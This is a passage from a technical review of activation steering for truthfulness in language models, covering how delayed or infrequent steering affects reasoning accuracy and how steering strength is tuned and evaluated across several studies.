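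The method also reduced accuracy on problems that need long reasoning. On MATH-500, accuracy was unchanged for the easiest of five difficulty levels but fell by 8.2 points for the hardest. On competition problems it fell by 7.0 points. Vitenko suggests that the steering removed checks that the model needed, although the tests do not rule out other causes. The cache is an unlikely cause because the cache test also used hard questions. If Vitenko is right, an answer can be fluent throughout and still be wrong because the model never went back to correct an early mistake.

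### Starting the push later

If early steered text does lasting harm, delaying the steering should help. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) tested this on three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*. Their vector makes a model more confident in its answers, so it stops checking them sooner. They added a small multiple of the vector at every token, either from the start or only after the first 5,000 tokens. The table shows average changes over five benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge.

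| Model | From the start: accuracy, in points | From the start: length | After 5,000 tokens: accuracy, in points | After 5,000 tokens: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | −2.3 | −15.2% | −0.7 | −7.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | −0.4 | −8.4% | +0.4 | −3.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | −1.2 | −20.0% | −0.7 | −10.4% |

Averaged over the three models, the delay recovered about three-quarters of the lost accuracy but gave up about half of the reduction in length. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues suggest that the first steps of reasoning shape the later ones, so a model that becomes too confident early on skips checks where they matter most. If so, the harm comes through the text the model has already written.

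A simpler explanation is that the delay reduced the total amount of steering. Qwen's answers on MMLU-Pro averaged 3,904 tokens without steering, so many of them must have ended before the delayed steering began, which left their accuracy unchanged. A useful comparison would be to steer only the first 5,000 tokens. If accuracy fell as much as under continuous steering, the early steering would be the cause.

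The results on AIME 2026, a hard mathematics competition, are less affected by this problem because the answers are much longer. Olmo's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 75.8% with steering from the start, but recovered to 79.2% with the delay. The distilled model's accuracy fell from 63.3% to 60.8% with steering from the start, and to 58.3% with the delay. The percentages are consistent with 120 attempts per condition, so these changes are two to six answers each, too few to settle whether starting later helps on the hardest problems.

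Vitenko also varied where steering started, from the first paragraph break to 1,024 tokens into answers that averaged about 3,900 tokens without steering. Steering shortened the answers by 44% to 52% across these starting points, and accuracy showed no steady trend. The uncertainty was about four to six points in either direction, so the experiment could easily have missed a benefit as large as the one in the confidence experiment.

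### How much the frequency of pushes explains

Vitenko suggests that the pushes may have been too rare to build up, and cites earlier work in which editing activations at every token made the output incoherent after a few turns. Steering was much more frequent in the test by Xenos and colleagues, where a 20-turn conversation could contain up to 6,000 steered tokens, compared with 36 in one of Vitenko's answers.

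Both studies measure strength as a share of the activation's length, so they can be roughly compared. If the harm from each push grows with the square of its strength and the harms add up, 36 pushes at a strength of 1 would do as much harm as 6,000 pushes at about 0.08. The weakest non-zero strength that Xenos and colleagues considered was 0.1, so under these assumptions any non-zero setting they could have chosen would do more total harm than Vitenko's. The square relationship probably does not hold for a push as strong as 1, and the two vectors may disturb a model by different amounts, but the calculation shows that the number of pushes could plausibly account for a large difference.

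The confidence experiment provides more direct evidence because it used the same vectors and models at different frequencies. When Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues steered only a single token, a strength of 1 worked best, measured in multiples of the raw mean difference rather than the activation's length. When they steered every token from the middle of an answer onwards, they tried strengths from 0.1 to 0.75, and the larger ones produced degenerate text that typically ran to the length limit. They chose 0.1 for steering from the start to avoid this. The usable strength was much higher for a single token, though those tests followed the text for at most 256 tokens and could have missed slower damage.

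How often a method steers only partly explains the damage. In the 20-turn test, contrastive covariance steering and contrastive activation addition both pushed every token, yet 83% of late replies were fluent with the first and 13% with the second. The methods differed only in their vectors and chosen strengths. Infrequent steering can also do serious damage. Under Vitenko's schedule, which steers at paragraph breaks, a 235B Qwen3 model reached the token limit in 39% of attempts at competition problems at a strength of 2, not far above the 1.5 chosen for that model. On the 1.7B model, reversing the vector at a strength of 1 raised the share of answers that reached the limit from 0.75% to 55%, although some of these answers may have been endless checking rather than broken text.

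The studies also differ in ways unrelated to steering. Vitenko tested single answers to mathematics questions, sampled at random, while Xenos and colleagues tested conversations about general concepts. To isolate the effect of steering frequency, a researcher would need to add the same vector to the same model at every token, at every tenth token and at paragraph breaks, adjusting the strength so that each schedule produces the same amount of the intended behaviour. Plotting fluency against position in the text would then show whether steering less often slows the decline or only starts it from a higher level.

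### Accuracy in long factual writing

None of these experiments measures what truthfulness steering does to the accuracy of a long factual text. The honesty conversations test whether a model discloses a failure described in its prompt, the 20-turn test counts mentions of a concept, and the two reasoning studies score only the final answer. A model could do well on all of them and still add false details to a long biography.

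The benefit of steering might grow with the length of the text, because preventing a false claim in the first paragraph also prevents the model from building on it later. But if steering makes the model repeat itself or avoid specific claims, a long text could become steadily less informative even if everything in it is true. Measuring factual precision and recall separately for the early and late parts of each text, at several steering strengths, would distinguish these outcomes.

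Such a test should also try different strengths on long texts from the start. Herbster and colleagues chose their strengths using single replies, and Xenos and colleagues used the first turn. A strength that looks harmless over a few dozen tokens can be too high for a conversation of several thousand.

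## How the strength is chosen, and tuning on the evaluation set

Researchers usually choose a steering strength by trying several values on a set of questions and keeping the one that scores best. The choice depends on which questions they use, how many values they try and which score they want to raise. If they also publish results on those same questions, the results can overstate how well the steering works.

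### How ITI got its strength

Li and colleagues set the number of heads (K = 48) and the steering strength (α = 15) before their main tests. They randomly drew 5% of TruthfulQA's 817 questions for fitting the probes and directions and another 5% for scoring, 81 questions across both sets. They tried combinations of K and α on LLaMA-7B and averaged the scores over five random seeds. They chose the final values "by considering multiple scores", so they used no formula to weigh truthfulness against informativeness and side effects.

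For most of their results, they then used two-fold cross-validation on all 817 questions. In each fold, they ranked the heads by probe accuracy on a fifth of the questions in one half, computed the directions from that whole half, and tested on the other half. So they never used a question to select the heads or compute the directions that steered its own answer. But the two test halves together contain every question, including the 81 they had already used in setting K and α.

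Li and colleagues searched for α again when they compared steering directions. They report using the same method, but this time they arrived at 20 for the mean difference instead of 15.

With so few tuning questions, a setting may look best by chance. Reusing those questions in the test may also inflate the score. And because every question comes from TruthfulQA, the chosen strength may suit that benchmark's style better than other questions.

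### Luck in a sweep on 41 questions

Suppose a setting would score 40% on an unlimited supply of questions. On 41 questions, its measured score has a standard error of about 8 points:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{41}} \approx 0.077$$

Comparing two settings on the same questions is more precise, because the questions are equally hard for both. If their verdicts differ on 10% of the questions, or about four of the 41, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points. That is still too large to distinguish α = 15 from α = 20 unless their true scores are far apart.

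Averaging over five seeds reduces the standard error from 7.7 to 3.4 points if each seed draws new questions. If every seed uses the same 41, averaging reduces only the randomness from fitting, not the noise from the choice of questions. Li and colleagues do not say whether the seeds used the same questions, though their total of 81 questions suggests that they did.

Noise matters more when a researcher compares many settings and keeps the best. The table assumes 20 equally good settings and shows how far, on average, the highest measured score exceeds the true score. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.8 between the settings' errors, because all the settings are tested on the same questions.

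| Data behind each score | Excess if errors are independent | Excess if errors mostly move together |
|---|---|---|
| The same 41 questions for every seed | 14.3 points | 6.4 points |
| 41 new questions for each of five seeds | 6.4 points | 2.9 points |

This excess disappears on new questions, where the chosen setting gets only its true score. For ITI, the noise therefore mainly makes the choice of α unreliable, and a better search might have found a better trade-off.

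The final results also vary between runs. Li and colleagues give standard deviations over five runs of the cross-validated test, including 0.0532 for the truthfulness rate with ITI. The column is labelled as a percentage, but this figure must be a fraction. One answer in 817 is 0.12 percentage points, so a standard deviation of 0.05 points would mean that the runs typically differed by less than one answer. The standard deviation is therefore 5.3 points for the truthfulness rate, and it is 5.0 points for the true\*informative score. With this much variation, a gap of three or four points between two strengths could easily reverse in another run, although Li and colleagues call the results quite stable.

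### How much the reused questions could add

Reusing the questions can explain very little of ITI's gain. If luck raised the score on the 41 scoring questions by 6.4 points, the score on all 817 would rise by 6.4 × 41/817, or 0.3 points. The largest excess in the table would add 0.7 points. If new questions were drawn for each seed, about 185 different ones would have been used for scoring, and the rise would be between 0.6 and 1.4 points. By comparison, ITI raised LLaMA-7B's truthfulness rate by 13.5 points in the cross-validated test.

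Tuning on the evaluation set is also less of a concern for ITI because Li and colleagues tuned only two numbers, the head count and the strength, on a tenth of the questions. Two numbers cannot store the answers to individual questions. Cross-validation protects against leakage in fitting the directions, where it would do the most harm because a direction has thousands of coordinates and could fit many of the answers.

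Choosing α separately within each half would have removed the remaining overlap. With about 408 questions for each choice, the standard error of a 40% score would have fallen to 2.4 points. The drawbacks are that this method needs a second sweep and might select two different strengths. If the strengths differed, the published score would measure the tuning procedure rather than a single value of α.

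### Fitting one benchmark's style

Testing a strength on a random held-out half of TruthfulQA does not show whether it works on other kinds of questions, because many of the questions in the two halves closely resemble each other. One question asks where it rains "literally all the time" and another where it "never ever" stops raining. The reference answer to both is that no such place exists. Most of the 22 superstition questions ask what happens if you do something, such as smash a mirror, and the usual reference answer is that nothing in particular happens.

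A model steered strongly enough to deny the premise of a question would therefore score well in both halves. ITI turned eight of the 22 superstition answers from false to true and none from true to false. Some of that may be a real gain in truthfulness, but a habit of answering "nothing happens" would produce the same result.

One remedy is to choose the strength on some of TruthfulQA's 38 categories and test it on the others. But all the questions would still have the same authors, prompt and pair of judges. Testing on other benchmarks is a stronger check. ITI did well when Li and colleagues applied it unchanged to three other benchmarks, so its setting is useful beyond TruthfulQA. But they tried only one strength there, so the best value for those benchmarks could be much lower or higher.

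### Different objectives select different strengths

The best strength depends on what the user wants, so better data would not settle it. Li and colleagues advise users to choose the strength, α, by trial and error, setting it higher if they are very cautious about false answers and lower if they also need helpful replies.

Their own results show how much the choice of steering method depends on the objective. The table shows which of the three versions of mean-difference steering described earlier (selected heads, all heads or selected coordinates) a researcher would choose under each of four rules.

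| Rule | Version chosen | Truthfulness rate | True\*informative score | Rise in cross-entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest truthfulness rate | Selected coordinates, α = 15 | 55.3% | 39.2% | 1.85 |
| Highest true\*informative score | Selected heads, α = 20 | 45.1% | 42.3% | 0.25 |
| Highest multiple-choice accuracy | Selected heads, α = 20 | 45.1% | 42.3% | 0.25 |
| Highest truthfulness rate with a rise in cross-entropy of at most 0.05 | All heads, α = 5 | 37.1% | 35.4% | 0.03 |

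Multiple-choice accuracy was nearly the same across the versions, at 28.8% for selected heads, 28.7% for selected coordinates and 28.3% for all heads. The standard deviation between runs was about 0.4 points. A researcher who tuned on this score alone could easily pick the version with selected coordinates, despite its much higher cross-entropy.

The same disagreement appeared in the sweep by Cheng, Gan and colleagues on Llama 2 7B chat, where the best setting for the true\*informative score was not the best for MC2.

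Calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, leads to yet another choice of strength. Researchers compute it by grouping answers by confidence, finding the gap in each group and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. A model that is right 40% of the time and always 40% confident has a calibration error of zero, while one that is right 60% of the time but always 80% confident has an error of 20 points. Choosing the strength by calibration error would favour the first model, even though it gives fewer correct answers.

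### Later protocols

Later papers separate tuning from testing in different ways. Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, tune their own method and every competing method on validation data. The table compares this with five other approaches.

| Protocol | Data for choosing the strength | Objective | Limit on side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 81 TruthfulQA questions, later part of the test | Several scores, weighed by judgment | None stated as a number |
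| Ding and colleagues | Separate calibration split | Strongest control | Applied after the choice |
| Herbster and colleagues | Apparently the same scenarios as the reported scores | Highest honesty score | Coherence at least 90% of the honest baseline |
| Miao and colleagues, ITI baseline | Validation split | Lowest calibration error | None |
| Sadeghi and Becker | Neutral sentences without truth labels | None, since the side effect sets the strength | Fixed KL divergence |
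| Taimeskhanov and colleagues (proposal) | Left to the user | Strongest presence of the concept | A quality budget, such as a maximum rise in cross-entropy |

### A separate split, but control before cost

Ding and colleagues hold out a calibration split from each of their datasets. For each candidate strength, they compute $P_j(\alpha)$, the average probability of the target answer on the calibration data of dataset $j$. They then choose:

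$$\alpha^* = \arg\max_{\alpha}\ \mathrm{Quantile}_q\{P_1(\alpha),\dots,P_J(\alpha)\}$$

Raising the quantile $q$ shifts the choice from a strength that works on nearly every dataset to one that works very well on a few. When several candidates are nearly tied, one in a flat part of the curve is preferred to an isolated peak. This is sensible because a peak at a single strength is often noise.

The chosen strength stays fixed for all later tests, including prompts that assign the model a role or encode the question in Base64, which prevents retuning a method for each condition. The calibration and test data don't overlap, so no question is used both to choose the strength and to evaluate it.

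The formula does not include side effects. Ding and colleagues choose the strength first, then check whether general accuracy has fallen by more than two points. A method can therefore fail at its strongest setting even if a slightly weaker one would pass. When used against hallucination at a strength of 20, their version of ITI lowered the general accuracy of Llama 2 7B chat by an average of 3.3 points. If the loss grows with the square of the strength and the benefit grows in proportion to it, a strength of 14 would pass, with a loss of about 1.6 points and about 70% of the benefit.

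The paper is also inconsistent about its rules. An appendix describes the search as a balance between steering strength and coherence, but the formula does not include coherence. The limit on instability is also unclear. By one definition, instability is the variance of a right-or-wrong score, which equals $p(1-p)$ for an accuracy of $p$. Staying below the limit of 0.02 would then require an accuracy above about 98% or below about 2%. The published values do not follow this definition, since the paper reports a variance of 0.07 for an accuracy of 88%, where the formula gives 0.11.

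### A floor on coherence

Herbster and colleagues choose the setting with the highest honesty score among those that keep at least 90% of the coherence the unsteered model has with an honest prompt. On Llama 3.3 70B, the baseline coherence was 95, so the minimum was 85.5, and the three chosen settings scored between 87 and 89.

A floor on one measure doesn't prevent losses on others. Uniform steering met the coherence floor but lost about 13 points on MMLU. If the MMLU loss were limited to two points instead, its strength would fall from 4 to about 1.6 under the quadratic law. The honesty gain would fall from 51 points to about 20, if it is proportional to strength. The method, which looked strong and nearly harmless under the coherence floor, would then look safe but weak.

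The search was also much larger than ITI's. For uniform steering on Llama, it covered 80 layers, five strengths and two choices of token positions, or up to 800 combinations. Herbster and colleagues argue that a small test set is enough because the differences between layers are large compared with the noise. That is reasonable for finding the right region of the model, but less so for ranking methods that score similarly. Each honesty score has a standard error of about 3 points. If ten settings were equally good and had independent errors, the highest score would be 4.6 points too high on average. That error is small compared with honesty gains of 38 to 53 points, but larger than the 2-point lead that steering to a target has over uniform steering.

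They avoided this problem on MASK and the general benchmarks by keeping the operating points fixed. In the conversation tests, they likewise reused strengths chosen on single replies.

### Tuning the competing methods too

A new method can look better than its rivals just because its developers tuned it more carefully. Miao and colleagues try to prevent this by tuning every method on validation data. Their validation sets contain 2,000 or 2,800 questions, so the standard error of an accuracy near 60% is only about one percentage point.

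CORAL itself is not activation steering in the usual sense. A small network reads the model's activations and predicts how far the probability $p_j$ of each answer option is from its ideal value of 1 or 0. CORAL centres these predictions so that they sum to zero, which gives a correction $\tilde r_j$ for each option, and then adjusts the probabilities:

$$p'_j = \frac{\max(p_j + \gamma\,\tilde r_j,\ 0)}{\sum_i \max(p_i + \gamma\,\tilde r_i,\ 0)}$$

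The strength γ acts only on the probabilities of ready-made options, so it doesn't affect fluency or answer length. Miao and colleagues tried twelve values from 0.25 to 3 and found that 1 worked best.

For ITI, they tried 24, 48 and 96 heads and six strengths from 0.5 to 3.0, and chose the strength with the lowest calibration error. These strengths multiply a vector of length 1 without ITI's standard deviation factor, so they aren't on the same scale as ITI's usual strength of 15. The grid leaves out zero, so the search would return one of these strengths even if all of them made calibration worse.

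A comparison can be unfair even when every method is tuned on validation data. Miao and colleagues compare the methods on accuracy too, but they did not choose ITI's strength for accuracy. The searches also differed in size. On DeepSeek 7B, they tried 360 combinations for CORAL (twelve strengths at each of 30 layers) and 36 for ITI, counting both kinds of direction.

On two benchmarks, ITI's published accuracy is also the same fraction of the few-shot accuracy in all three models: 91.6% on HellaSwag, which tests sentence completion, and 61.4% on a mathematics benchmark. Separate measurements would almost never give such constant ratios, so these figures are poor evidence of how ITI performs when it is well tuned.

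Miao and colleagues trained CORAL on two benchmarks and applied it to four others without retraining, which is a useful test for overfitting to one benchmark. Accuracy rose on all four.

### Budgets and rules fixed in advance

Sadeghi and Becker set the strength with a KL budget on neutral text, so they don't tune it on truthfulness. They interpolate between tested strengths using the square root of the KL divergence, which is proportional to strength when the steering is weak.

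They also wrote down their criteria before running the experiments. To claim that a direction steers better than the mean difference, they had to choose it on one set of held-out data and find at least a 10% larger effect on another, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. For truthfulness, the largest gain was 9.6%, so the claim failed, though without the rule that gain could easily have been presented as an improvement.

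Results can still be noisy when they are judged by fixed rules. Sadeghi and Becker also compared steering only flagged questions with steering every question. They required the selective method to keep at least 80% of the gain in abstentions on uncertain errors and to lose at most half as many correct answers. In Gemma, it kept 95% of the gain but failed the second requirement because it lost four correct answers instead of five. These counts are too small for a firm conclusion either way.

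Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest choosing the strength in two steps. The user first finds how far the strength can rise before the output clearly degenerates, for example by collapsing onto a few tokens or no longer depending on the prompt. Within that range, the user picks the strength that makes the concept most common while keeping the rise in cross-entropy below a set limit. Siu and colleagues used a KL limit in a similar way.

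The quadratic law could shorten this search. If a weak push of strength $\alpha_1$ raises cross-entropy by $\Delta_1$, a budget of $b$ should allow a strength of about:

$$\alpha \approx \alpha_1\sqrt{b/\Delta_1}$$

When Li and colleagues fitted ITI on 5% of the questions, it raised LLaMA-7B's cross-entropy by 0.32 nats at α = 15. If this increase is proportional to α², a limit of 0.1 nats would allow an α of about 8.4. The gain in truthfulness would then be about 10 points instead of 17.5, assuming it is proportional to α. The α² relationship holds only for weak steering, so the user would still need to measure cross-entropy and truthfulness at the predicted α.

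For truthfulness, the concept score in the second step would need to be replaced, and the share of answers that are both true and informative would be a better target than the truthfulness rate. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also find that the strength at which a token's probability peaks varies with the prompt, so any single strength will be too weak for some questions and too strong for others.

### What a paper needs to report

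To let readers check a claimed trade-off, a paper should give:

- The layer, the token positions and the size of the push, both in the method's own unit and relative to the activation's length.
- Every strength the researchers tried, including zero, and whether the chosen one was at the edge of the range.
- Which questions they used to find the direction, to choose the strength and to compute the final score, with the number in each set and any overlap.
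- The exact rule for choosing the strength, including any limit on side effects, and whether they fixed it before seeing the results.
- The truthfulness rate, the informativeness rate and the share of answers that are both, at every strength, along with fluency, general knowledge and answer length.
- The variation between runs, and whether each run used new questions.
- The search range and objective for each competing method.

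A paper should use enough questions to support the difference it claims. If two strengths get different verdicts on 10% of questions, a 3-point gap between them needs about 440 questions to reach two standard errors. A tenth of TruthfulQA is too small for that, though the full set is large enough.

Publishing the individual answers at every strength would be even more useful. A reader who cares more about lost correct answers than about false ones, or who can accept only a small loss of fluency, could then choose a different strength without rerunning the model.
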